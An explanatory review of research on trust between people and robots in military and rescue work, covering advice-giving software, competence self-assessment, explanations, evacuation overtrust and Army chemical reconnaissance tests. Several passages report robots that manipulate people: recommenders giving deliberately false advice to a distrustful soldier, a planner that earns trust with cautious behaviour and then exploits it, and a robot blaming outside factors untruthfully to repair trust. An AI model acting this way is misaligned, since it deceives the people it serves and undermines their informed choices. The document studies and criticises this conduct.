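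They give each level of trust a value and reward the robot for the change in that value at each site. Apart from discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, the gains and losses along the way cancel out, so the total depends only on trust at the start, which the robot can't affect, and trust at the end. By limiting how much the value of final trust can vary, the designer limits how much mission performance the robot will give up to gain trust.

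In the simulation, the first site had only a 6% chance of a threat, so the honest advice was to go without the gear. With no trust reward, the robot reversed its advice once trust fell below about half. Allowing a loss of 30 units made it honest at more levels of trust, and allowing 300 made it honest at most of them.

The designer can also reward movement towards a chosen level of trust, such as one that matches the robot's accuracy. This is safer than rewarding ever more trust, which could lead to overtrust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives similar advice. Its best-performing simulated team had only moderate trust, at 63 on the paper's scale.

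Both corrections still allow the software to give false advice if doing so saves enough. A stricter design would forbid it to recommend an option that it calculates to be worse for the person. Displaying the probability of a threat would also help, since advice to go without gear would look odd beside a 90% chance of a threat. The drone's percentage provided this check in the 40-site task, but the check was incomplete because the recommender also had information that the person couldn't see.

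### Influence and manipulation

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's goals. It considers influence acceptable when it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. Tricking a distrustful person into wearing gear they need may serve their goals, but it isn't transparent. It also leaves no room for informed refusal, because the robot gave its advice in order to have it refused.

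A robot can also exploit people's trust. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) modelled people who try to learn a robot's goal by assuming that it acts in the best way to reach it. A robot that uses this model can choose actions for their effect on the person's beliefs.

The three recommenders used a version of the disuse assumption. Bhat and colleagues say this assumption removes the manipulation problem only as long as the person and the machine have the same priorities. If the machine gives speed more weight than the person does, it could gain by offering cautious advice early, when little depends on it, and using the resulting trust to push risky advice later. Bhat and colleagues also describe a related planner by Zahedi and colleagues, which chooses behaviour that people find trustworthy while trust is low and switches to more efficient behaviour that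 they find less trustworthy once trust is high. That may be reasonable if the person misunderstands the task, but not if the person disagrees about how much danger to accept.

### When the person's priorities are reckless

Adopting the person's priorities removes that conflict, and there is a good case for doing so when the person deciding is also the one who may be shot. But if those priorities are reckless, the robot's advice will be too. In the simulations, a weight of 0.6 on health puts the cut-off at 67%, so the robot would advise a soldier to enter without protection when the chance of a gunman was 60%.

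The Michigan experiments could not show how serious this problem is. Most participants cared more about health than time, and only a simulated soldier could be hurt. The performance score also weighted health and time by each participant's own stated priorities, so a team could score well even if its soldier nearly died. A participant who gave health a weight of 0.1 would score 38 by finishing with 20% of health and 40% of the time left, but only 18 by finishing with 90% of health and 10% of the time left.

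A teammate may also seem reckless because the software's model is wrong. A medic who runs into a building without waiting for the armoured robot may have heard a casualty inside. If the software models only health and time, it will infer that the medic cares little about health, and may then advise against protection at the next building, where there is no casualty. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) analyses a related problem. A robot whose model leaves out something that matters to the person obeys less often than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more often. The paper recommends a more complex model for designers who want a robot to err on the side of obedience.

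If the robot obeyed the medic, it would protect the medic's right to decide, but its advice at the next building would not be corrected. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot's model of a user can also become self-confirming, because people adapt to how the robot treats them. In the two-kinds example, after the participant accepted one piece of risky advice, the software's estimate of the probability that the participant was cautious fell from 50% to 38%. A cautious person who accepted the advice only out of trust would then get riskier advice, and might accept that too. The software accounts for trust, which weakens this effect, but only if its estimate of trust is about right.

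Webb and Hunt doubt that robots can work out the right values for themselves in dangerous and morally sensitive situations. They leave that responsibility with people, including commanders and those on the spot, and want the team to agree before a mission on when a robot must hand a decision back. For example, a robot that had to choose between watching a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian should refer the choice to a human teammate.

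For the armoured robot, a commander could set a minimum weight on health and let the software adapt to each soldier above that minimum. With a minimum of 0.8, the recommender would always advise protection when the chance of a threat was above 25%. Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none, but they have not tested such a limit. Soldiers who wanted to move faster might trust the recommender somewhat less. The recommender could reduce this loss of trust by stating the chance of a threat and explaining that its advice follows the commander's limit. The soldier could still decide to go in without protection.

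## Robots that assess and report their own competence

A robot assesses its competence by estimating how likely it is to complete a whole task to a specified standard. This is different from its confidence in a single reading. A scout robot may report a 96% probability that the first room is empty and still have little chance of scanning the next eleven, because rubble blocks the corridor or its battery is low. A commander needs the competence estimate to decide whether to send the robot alone, have someone drive it remotely or leave it behind.

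### How simulated missions become a score

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a way to calculate such an estimate, which they call factorized machine self-confidence. The software scores five factors separately:

- whether the robot has interpreted the user's instructions correctly
- whether its model of the world matches what it observes
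- whether its planning software is good enough for the task
- whether its plan is likely to lead to an acceptable outcome
- how well it has done on similar tasks before

They work out full calculations only for the planning software and the expected outcome. The rest are harder. For example, there is no straightforward test of whether a robot's model includes everything the user cares about.

Their running example is a delivery truck that has to reach its destination without a motorcycle gang catching it. Before the truck leaves, the software simulates the trip many times and gives each simulated trip a reward, which is high for a quick delivery and very low for a capture. Someone sets the lowest acceptable reward. Let G be the average amount by which trips beat this standard, counting trips that fail it as zero. Let S be the average shortfall, counting trips that meet the standard as zero.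 The outcome score is

(G − S) / (G + S),

which runs from −1 to 1. If half of the trips beat the standard by 25 points and half fall short by 5, G is 12.5, S is 2.5 and the score is 0.67.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) turned a score of this kind into words. A score between −0.25 and 0.25 is "fair", one above that and up to 0.75 is "good", and anything higher is "very good". The matching negative ranges are "bad" and "very bad". The operator reads a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

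An operator could easily take "good" to mean that the robot will probably succeed. The table shows three robots that would all score 0.67. The first is the example above, and the other two use illustrative figures.

| Simulated results | G | S | Statement | Chance of meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% beat it by 25, 50% miss it by 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | Good | 50% |
| 98% beat it by 10, 2% miss it by 98 | 9.8 | 1.96 | Good | 98% |
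| 10% beat it by 90, 90% miss it by 2 | 9 | 1.8 | Good | 10% |

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that one score can hide such differences. For tasks that either succeed or fail, they suggest reporting only the chance of meeting the standard. A commander could use that figure more easily, but it leaves out how bad the failures are, and the second robot's rare failures are disastrous. A useful report would give both the chance of failure and what failure would probably involve, such as a late return or the loss of the only robot.

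A low outcome score can also have more than one cause. In one of their simulations, every trip fell short because the planning software had not finished working out its plan. An operator who saw only the score might cancel the mission as too dangerous when the robot needed more computing time. The score for planning software helps identify this problem because it compares the planner's simulated results with those of a planner the designers trust. Planners that looked about ten steps ahead did well on a small road network and badly on a larger one, so a robot with a good record in small buildings could get a low planning score in a large one.

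Both scores depend on the robot's own model of the world. If the model omits a hole in the floor, the simulated robots will never fall into it. Designers can check for overconfidence afterwards with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. A robot that predicts a 90% chance of success every time and succeeds on six missions in ten scores 0.33. If it had predicted 60%, it would have scored 0.24. The Brier score measures only the predictions, so a robot that nearly always fails scores well if it predicts that it will nearly always fail.

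In an earlier study that Israelsen and colleagues summarise, 255 online participants authorised or cancelled simulated deliveries. They lost a lot for approving a delivery that ended in capture and a little for cancelling a delivery. Those who saw statements about both the expected outcome and the planning software did significantly better than the other groups and reported slightly more trust.

### An operator who can take over

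Many operators can also let the robot drive part of the way and take over for the rest. Conlon and colleagues tested whether a statement from the robot beforehand helps people divide the driving sensibly. Their 155 online participants had to get a simulated ground robot across a grid of obstacles, debris and craters, most of it dark until the robot came near. They could switch between manual and automatic control or abort at any time. Debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself, and entering a crater ended the task. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every manual move.

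Every participant did some tasks with a statement from the robot and some without. For one group the statement came from 100 simulations of the map, and for the other the software picked it at random. Some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that chose half of its moves at random.

Teams failed significantly less often with a simulation-based statement than with none. Part of the improvement came from aborting more often, which saves the robot but leaves the building unsearched.

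The researchers measured who held control by subtracting the person's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total number of moves. The result is 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the person did. With 30 moves by the robot and 10 by the person, it is 0.5. People drove more after the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" than after "good" or "very good", as the researchers had hoped. But they tended to follow the robot's statement whether or not it was accurate. This supports the worry, prompted by the rifle-mounted aids, that people will follow a false reliability figure as closely as a true one.

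Participants still let the robot do some of the driving after a poor self-assessment, and Conlon and colleagues wonder whether the participants were biased towards automation. The scoring may also explain it, because participants lost 3 points for driving 30 squares by hand and 5 for a failure. Taking over for that distance was therefore worthwhile only if the robot had more than a 60% chance of failing, even for someone who never hit a crater.

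The statements changed what people did with the robot but had little effect on their trust in it. People rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher with simulation-based statements, but chance could explain both differences. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes them as small increases. How well the robot drove had a large effect on trust.

The erratic robot's statements about its own competence may have been too favourable. As the paper describes them, the simulations followed the robot's planned moves, but the robot ignored its plan half of the time. A real robot with a damaged wheel would have the same problem if its software simulated an undamaged wheel.

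### Explaining the robot's purpose in advance

A simpler briefing explains what the robot is supposed to do. In Rosenthal and Carter (2020), *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, 60 people played the video game Snake while a toy-sized robot crossed three maps, each about a metre wide. They had to press a button when the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as water. Half of them also heard beforehand that the robot's programmers had meant it to avoid those squares.

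On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation played more actively and lost fewer games. By the third map the difference had disappeared, probably because everyone had learned how the robot behaved. The explanation had no overall effect on trust and did not make people slower to report errors. When the robot entered a forbidden square, those who had heard the explanation tended to rate it as malfunctioning more than the others did.

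The explanation covered what counted as a mistake but not how often to expect one. Every participant saw the robot break its rule on two of the three maps, so the explanation encouraged them to look away from a robot that was often wrong. Looking away had no serious consequences because each run lasted about a minute and the robot was on the table beside them. A soldier who hears that a robot avoids mined ground should also hear how often it fails to.

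### When the estimate goes out of date

A robot's estimate of its competence can become outdated, for example if a ceiling collapses. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) had their robot compare its position every second with the positions it had predicted. The robot used this comparison to calculate a surprise index, the probability of an observation at least as unlikely as the real one. If the robot had predicted it would be 4 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but was at 2 metres, the index would be about 0.05. When the index fell below a threshold, the robot reran its simulations and sent the operator a new estimate.

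In simulated tests, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when the patch was unexpected and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way. A higher threshold made the robot's estimates more accurate but triggered more simulations. Each comparison took 0.003 seconds, but each new round of simulations took about 46 seconds. The robot was supposed to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving, so one round took most of the time allowed for the drive.

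This check can detect only the problems its designers chose to monitor, which in these tests were those that affected the robot's position. A scout robot whose chemical sensor had failed would keep to its predicted path and pass the check, so the operator would still see "good confidence" even though the robot could not detect chemicals. Designers would need to include the sensor's readings in the check, for example by periodically exposing the sensor to a harmless test chemical.

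In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues describe a robot that judges its performance by tracking whether the assumptions behind its design hold. This could cover a faulty sensor, but only if someone has listed the assumption that the sensor works. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) add an estimate of whether the robot's self-assessment is correct.

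### Committing to a detection or looking again

Even a competent robot will get some unclear images. *Co-GLANCE* (Podolinsky, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a drone and a four-legged ground robot that commits to a detection only if the detection passes a statistical test. Otherwise, the system keeps a set of possibilities and sends the ground robot for a closer look. It runs on the robots' own computers, so it works without a network connection.

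The test requires a batch of earlier detections whose true labels the designers know. For each detection, the software gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1. The designers first look for a threshold above which the top-scoring label is wrong less than 20% of the time, even after they add an allowance for the limited size of the batch. The allowance is large enough that, with at least 90% probability, labels above the threshold will be right at least 80% of the time. The robots commit to those labels.

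When a detection falls below the threshold, the system uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels instead of one. The designers take earlier detections that fell below the threshold and set a cut-off at the score that about 80% of the true labels reached. For a new detection, the set contains every label that scores at or above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.11, an object that scores 0.55 as a car and 0.30 as a ship would be labelled "car or ship".

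Podolinsky and colleagues illustrate the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They used 4,000 images to set the thresholds and 6,000 to test them. The software assigned a single label to 31.6% of the test images, and 81.6% of those labels were correct. For the rest, the set of possible labels contained the true one 80.5% of the time.

| Result | Share of all test images |
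|---|---|
| Committed to the right label | 25.8% |
| Committed to a wrong label | 5.8% |
| Gave a set that contained the right label | 55.0% |
| Gave a set that did not contain it | 13.4% |

The sets held 2.85 labels on average, so they ruled out about seven of the ten possibilities. Such a set could help a team decide what to do next. "Soldier or civilian" is more informative than the rifle aid's "unknown", and it gives the ground robot something definite to check, such as whether the person is carrying a weapon.

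There is much less evidence from real robots. The researchers set a threshold using 126 detections of people from the drone and tested it on 30 more. The system kept 15, 12 of them correct, and marked the other 15 for another look. Without the threshold, 36% of detections were wrong. Twelve out of 15 is exactly 80%, but a system that was right only 60% of the time would do at least that well in about one trial in eleven. The paper presents these results for reference, not as proof that the guarantee holds.

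### What an 80% guarantee leaves open

The guarantee for committed detections limits how many of them are wrong, but not how many people the robots miss. Suppose 20 people are hiding at a site, and the system commits to 12 detections, ten of them people and two of them bushes. It is right 83% of the time, so it meets the standard, but it has found only half of the people. Someone behind a wall produces no detection, so no threshold applies to them. In two outdoor trials, the system scored only 7.5 out of 12 for finding places where a person could hide.

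The guarantee for the sets is also an average, so they may include the right label less often for threats. If 100 of 1,000 objects are gunmen, a system could include the right label for 801 of the 900 harmless objects and for none of the gunmen, and still be right 80% of the time. The results for real robots show a smaller gap of this kind. The system also decides whether the drone, the ground robot or both should inspect each hiding place, with a target of being right 85% of the time. It was right 87% of the time overall, but only 78% for places that needed both robots.

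Designers could avoid this by setting a separate cut-off using only examples of gunmen. But under the paper's formula, they would need at least 99 examples to guarantee that the set includes "gunman" for 99% of the gunmen the robot detects. The examples would also have to resemble the gunmen on the mission.

All of these figures hold only if new detections come from the same conditions as the earlier ones. Smoke, darkness or unfamiliar clothing can break the guarantee without changing anything in the report. The 126 earlier detections may also have been less varied than their number suggests. The recordings in the dataset follow a construction worker and two people in camouflage, so many detections were probably repeated views of the same people. A threshold set for a drone 10 metres up may also be wrong for the ground robot, which is supposed to settle the doubtful cases with a camera half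 a metre off the ground.

A robot could therefore report "probably a person; this detector is right four times in five in daylight on open ground". If the robot does not commit to an answer, the guarantee is no reason to call the site safe.

### Uncertainty shown by movement

People working next to a robot may have no hand free for a screen and may not hear a spoken message. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot arm could show uncertainty through movement. They varied how far the arm committed to its goal and how much of its movement went into checking. They labelled the resulting movements confidence (moving straight to an object), curiosity (approaching while changing its viewing angle), hesitance (stopping and wavering), fear (backing away while watching) and inactivity (neither doing the task nor checking). When people watched videos of the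 movements, they chose the intended label more often than any other for every movement, and significantly more often than chance.

Signalling through movement would suit a bomb-disposal robot working within sight of its team, where a pause in front of a package could warn them to wait before anyone had time to read a message. It would not help people outside a building that the robot has entered. Movement also cannot show whether the chance of a threat is 8% or 33%, and the team may mistake its cause. If the robot backs away because its camera cannot make out the package, they may think it has found a bomb. If it stops because its wheels have jammed, they may think it is unsure. A short message such as "stopped: camera blocked" would explain the movement once someone was free to listen.

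## When rescue robots explain themselves or decline a request

A person outside a building can't see what the robot inside sees, and may be too busy to read its messages when they arrive. Designers must therefore choose whether the robot explains itself automatically or only when someone asks. They must also decide what the robot should do when a teammate calls for help while it is helping someone else.

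### Explaining automatically or on request

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, tested the first choice in the video game Minecraft. Each of 60 participants, mostly students, worked with a robot that searched a partly collapsed building for victims. A researcher on the other side of a wall steered the robot and answered for it with scripted phrases. The participant watched the robot's camera feed, exchanged text messages with it, and marked victims and structural damage on a paper floor plan.

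Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. In each one, debris blocked four places on the robot's planned route, and holes in walls gave it four new ways into rooms. The four groups of 15 differed in what they heard when the robot left its route.

| Group | Reason for leaving the route | Who started the practice chat |
|---|---|---|
| Always explain | The robot gave it automatically and answered further questions | Robot |
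| Explain if asked | The robot gave it only on request | Robot |
| Pull prime | The robot gave it only on request | Participant |
| Never explain | The robot politely declined to give it | Robot |

The four groups did not differ reliably in workload, trust or the share of victims they marked correctly. They also did not differ reliably overall in how accurately they marked damage on the map, which the researchers used to measure shared situation awareness. The "always explain" group marked damage more accurately than the "pull prime" group, but this was one of six possible comparisons between groups. If all four groups were alike, at least one of six independent comparisons would look this strong about 11% of the time.

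Automatic explanations were not clearly better than no explanations. Chiou and colleagues point out that participants could often see the blockage on the video. The "always explain" group also had the least experience with Minecraft, which may have hidden some benefit.

Priming people to ask questions made them ask more, but mainly about where the robot was and what it had found, not why it had changed course. The extra conversation did not improve their maps. Chiou and colleagues count at least five steps in asking a question: working out what you need to know, wording the question, sending it, watching for the answer and taking it in. A message that arrives unasked requires only the last two.

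The pilot tests may be more informative than the experiment. When the robot waited for questions, most participants didn't ask any, which is why the researchers added the primed group. Someone who was looking at the floor plan when the robot skipped a room may not know there is anything to ask about.

The paper concludes that a moderate number of explanations works best, based on a statistical model of all the missions rather than a comparison of the four groups. If the model's coefficients refer to plain counts, both victim-finding and map accuracy peaked at about one answered "why" question per mission. But confused people may ask more questions, so the questions could be a symptom of poor performance as well as a cause. In the same model, map accuracy peaked at a moderate number of unprompted messages from the robot, while victim-finding reached a low point.

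Chiou and colleagues recommend that a robot both volunteer its reasons and answer questions. This seems sensible when the robot departs from an agreed plan, though their results support it only weakly. Taking the initiative may also help in an evacuation. In a simulation with 20 people, Guy Hoffman and others compared a robot that started the evacuation and pulled towards the exit with one that waited for instructions. The robot that took the initiative was more effective when people faced the emergency for the first time.

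### A robot that does not come when called

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting game in which the robot, unlike the one in Minecraft, refused a request for help. Each of 38 players searched a burning building with a robot, putting out some fires alone and others with its help. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a shared fire, but it stayed away for 30 seconds because, out of the player's sight, it was helping someone else leave the building.

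Half of the players got only the message "I'm busy" from the robot. The other half read that it couldn't come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate. Players rated their trust in the robot nine times, using a pop-up scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | Trust before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

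Trust initially fell almost as much when players were told the reason (3.2 points) as when they weren't (3.9 points). By the end, however, players who knew the reason had regained nearly all of the lost trust, while the others had regained only about half. Webb and colleagues suggest that people's immediate emotional reaction to rejection may be separate from their later judgement. The robot's return may also have mattered. The longer message implied that the robot would come once the evacuee was safe, and it came 30 seconds later. "I'm busy" gave players nothing to check the robot's behaviour against.

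A 20-question trust survey before and after the game gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Average scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 when the robot said "I'm busy" and from 72.2 to 66.4 when it gave the reason. Webb and colleagues treat this as further support because only the first fall was statistically significant, but the falls were almost the same size, at 6.4 and 5.8 points. The difference was clearer in how players saw the robot's motives. Their ratings of its integrity and of how far it acted as part of the team rose when they knew the reason and fell when they didn't.

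The game also couldn't show whether lower trust changes what people do, because players had to use the robot for the shared fires however they felt about it. A real firefighter might stop calling the robot or try to deal with a dangerous fire alone.

### What a refusing robot owes its teammate

Staying with the evacuee was right only if leaving would have done more harm than the delay. Suppose leaving would raise the evacuee's risk of death by 20 percentage points. A 30-second delay might raise the teammate's risk by 1 point if the fire is small, but by 30 points if the teammate is trapped. The robot can estimate the added risk to the evacuee, but only the teammate knows which of the other two figures applies.

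If one call in 20 comes from a trapped teammate, a delay adds about 2.5 points of risk on average (0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1). A robot that treats all calls alike should therefore stay with the evacuee, but this will be the wrong choice for the one call in 20 that comes from a trapped teammate. A separate button for urgent calls would prevent this error without a conversation.

The teammate also needs to know how long the delay will last. If another helper is 90 seconds away, it makes sense to wait for a robot that will arrive in 30 seconds, but not for one that needs five minutes. Neither message in the game included a time. A better message would be "Helping a casualty to the exit, with you in about 30 seconds; press urgent if you are trapped."

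Webb and Hunt want people to make morally sensitive choices, but the robot in the firefighting game chose between two people's needs by itself. Referring the choice to the player would not have helped much, because the player could see only one of the two emergencies. A commander who received both reports could judge better, but might take longer than the 30 seconds at stake. The team could settle such cases before the mission. For example, it might let the robot delay a request for up to a minute to protect a life, but not to finish mapping a room. The robot would have to refer longer delays to the commander.

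A robot that has lost its radio link can't explain anything. In the movement study that Webb and Hunt describe, researchers deliberately interrupted communications, and a robot did not come when it was needed. "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead," one participant said. People were especially frustrated when an unresponsive robot was close by. Webb and Hunt suggest that lights or sounds could show a robot's state. If a light meant "no radio contact", the person would at least know to stop waiting for an answer.

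An explanation must also be true, and a teammate in another room usually can't check it. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot didn't follow a person's directions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside factors and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A designer who chose the wording that best repaired trust would have the robot blame outside factors even when they weren't the cause.

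### Following a robot that has already failed

The mock building fire mentioned earlier is the best-known example of overtrust in a robot. In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

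*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Because that half included only 13 people, the true rate at which people follow a robot after seeing it perform badly could be as low as about 80%, which is still very high. When the researchers tried more obvious failures on other volunteers, some followed the robot's directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

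Online participants behaved very differently. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, put people in a simulated office with 30 seconds to escape a fire. In the emergency, 71% of those the robot had earlier guided efficiently to a meeting room followed it, compared with 24% of those it had taken on a detour. Across the whole experiment, most people who rejected its guidance went to a nearby marked exit.

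An apology or a promise to do better made no reliable difference when the robot gave it right after the detour. When the robot gave either one during the emergency, the share of people who followed it returned to about the share who followed the efficient robot. The message "This exit is closer" had the same effect, although the marked exit was about as near. Robinette and colleagues advise that a robot save its apology for the next time someone has to decide whether to trust it.

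The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the difference between an early and a late apology could be due to chance. The analysis also left out people who couldn't recall the robot's message. Those who noticed a speech bubble during a fire were probably already looking at the robot, so leaving out the others may exaggerate the effect of late messages.

### Why online participants followed the crowd

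A later online study produced the often-quoted figure that 78% of people followed a crowd instead of a robot that gave no explanation. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, gave 480 participants 40 seconds to leave a simulated office. Some saw a crowd running the opposite way from the robot's directions. Some had a robot that led them all the way out, and others had a series of stationary robots, each pointing to the next. The table shows how many followed the robot's directions.

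| | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leading robot, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leading robot, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Pointing robots, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Pointing robots, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

The 78% figure comes from the group with a crowd and a leading robot that had made an earlier mistake. The remaining 10% or so followed neither the robot nor the crowd. Without the crowd, 60% of people followed the same robot despite its mistake, so the lack of an explanation was only part of the reason so few followed it when the crowd was there.

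In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues then had that robot speak. In every version, it asked whether the person would like to follow it, and in most it also gave a reason.

| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from the earlier study) | 12% |
| Request with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
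| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages had a statistically significant advantage over silence. A longer explanation, which described the emergency and how the robot found exits, persuaded no more people than the short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation, a serious delay when people have only 40 seconds to get out.

The most persuasive reason was misleading, because both exits were the same distance away. Neither following the crowd nor following the robot was the better choice in this simulation, so the study shows that a reason can change where people go, but not that it helps them choose the right exit. The town search in which a robot said how confident it was tested explanations better, because people could reject its wrong reports and follow its right ones.

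The crowd explains part of the gap between the mock fire and the 78%, since people in the mock fire had nobody else to follow. A crowd is evidence of where the exit is, and it is hard to ignore. The problem also occurs off screen. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes another group's simulated evacuation, in which a physical robot got only about 12% of the evacuees to follow it.

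But the crowd can't explain why only 24% of people followed the faulty robot in the earlier online study, which had no crowd. Smoke and a real alarm may have made a difference. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger may hand responsibility to the robot. The Georgia Tech researchers thought that under time pressure the robot may have become an authority figure. They also worried that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot", in words quoted by The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

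A smaller difference in procedure may matter too. Just before the emergency, the researchers asked the online participants whether the robot had guided them well, which reminded them of its mistake. The volunteers in the building filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article.

A larger physical study supports the view that people readily follow real robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during experiments with 112 people. Some people met a single robot and others a team, and overall 95% followed the guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. If only 27% had followed the team, as with the pointing robots online, the overall rate could not have been 95% unless hardly anyone had met the team. So the simulation seems to have been a poor guide to how people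 respond to pointing robots in a building.

No experiment has yet tested whether people follow a physical robot with a record of mistakes when the real people around them ignore it. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) lists as future work a test in which actors ignore the robot's directions. Until someone runs such an experiment, the mock fire result is a warning about people who are alone with a robot, and the 78% figure about people who can see others leaving.

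### Enough trust for the task

Apologies and explanations are ways to repair trust after something goes wrong. Webb and Hunt propose a different aim, "satisficing trust", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. They treat trust as a judgement of a robot's capability, predictability and integrity. How much trust a team needs depends on the situation. It needs little to let a slow rover map an empty building on its own, but more than it is likely to have to let an unreliable drone fly near civilians.

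When a team trusts a robot too little for the task, it can raise that trust, for example with an explanation, or have a person take more control so that the task requires less trust. A team that distrusts a drone near civilians can have someone fly it. Repairing trust after a failure is therefore only one option, and sometimes not the best one. When the team trusts the robot more than its abilities justify, the robot should warn of its limits to lower that trust.

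Under the proposal, people would learn before the mission how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, and the team would write down what will trigger a change of control. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people give the robot tasks, override it or keep their distance. Each robot would keep one estimate of how far its teammates trust it and another of how far it should trust them. Afterwards, the team would review the records and ask whether other actions would have worked better.

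The direct evidence for this is thin. It is mainly the link between trust and matching movement in the 22-person study, which doesn't show that a robot could use movement to manage trust. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that the measures of trust need more research. They outline the system in their chapter but don't test it on a mission, so nobody knows whether a team that used it would do better than one that relied on apologies and explanations.

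Researchers would also have to find out how much trust people need to keep working with a robot. In the firefighting game, players who had read only "I'm busy" ended with an average trust of 6.2. If people will keep working with a robot when their trust is at 6, the explanation repaired more trust than the mission needed, but if they stop at 7, it was essential. The game could not settle this because players had no choice about whether to keep working with the robot.

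In the mock fire, everyone in the main experiment followed the robot closely and nobody overrode it, so software that tracked only such behaviour would have estimated that trust was high and needed no attention. To detect that trust was too high, the software would also have needed an estimate of the robot's competence. With that estimate, a robot that had just gone to the wrong room could have told people to use the marked exit.

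Handing control to a person who is somewhere else can cause a delay. The Minecraft participants rated their workload at an average of 24.5 out of 30 while only watching, chatting and marking a map. Someone that busy might need a long time to work out where the robot is and what is around it before steering it safely. Researchers could measure that delay by having a robot hand over control without warning halfway through a search, which would show how early the robot has to ask for help.

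## Unmanned chemical reconnaissance in the US Army since 2006

Most of the robots in these experiments were simulated or steered by a researcher. Equipment that soldiers will use near real chemical agents has to pass official tests, and the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) publishes short reports on many of these tests. Its reports on one line of Army equipment start with a crewed vehicle and end with sensors that may not have their own vehicle.

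### Fumes in the crew compartment

The Army bought the Stryker Nuclear, Biological and Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle, an armoured vehicle with a crew of four, to replace the Fox. Like the Fox, it had two sampling wheels that picked up liquid from the road for a mass spectrometer to analyse. It also carried detectors for vapour, biological agents, radiation and distant chemical clouds.

DOT&E's *Stryker* report for fiscal 2006 lists the faults that early tests exposed. Fumes in the crew compartment set off the automatic chemical alarm. The vehicle had a filter and raised air pressure to keep agents out, so a true alarm inside would have meant that this protection had failed. A crew could hardly ignore such an alarm, but after a few false ones they would have had little reason to believe it. The system also took more than 55 minutes to start from cold, and during that time the lack of an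 alarm did not show that the air was safe. Cabin noise made speech hard to understand.

Later DOT&E reports still list the alarm among the vehicle's equipment but do not mention whether engineers kept the fumes away from it, raised its threshold or left the fault uncorrected.

### Why the Army needed three vehicles

The Army tested the vehicle with soldiers in 2006 and 2010. DOT&E's *Stryker* report for fiscal 2007 found that a single vehicle was not effective, but that a platoon of three was "operationally effective" (able to do its job) for two kinds of mission because the vehicles' sensors compensated for one another's limitations.

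Suppose, for illustration, that one vehicle detects 60% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 10% of quiet days. If a platoon of three vehicles acts on any alarm and the vehicles err independently, it will detect 94% of attacks (1 − 0.4³) but have a false alarm on 27% of quiet days (1 − 0.9³). Like lowering the alarm threshold, adding vehicles in this way increases both detections and false alarms. A squad of two would detect 84% of attacks. The Army planned to give squads of two to its heavy brigades, although the test had not adequately covered them.

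| | 2006 test | 2010 test |
|---|---|---|
| Searching roads for chemicals | Effective with three vehicles | Effective |
| Searching open country for chemicals | Not effective | Not effective |
| Watching an area for chemicals | Effective with three vehicles | Not effective |
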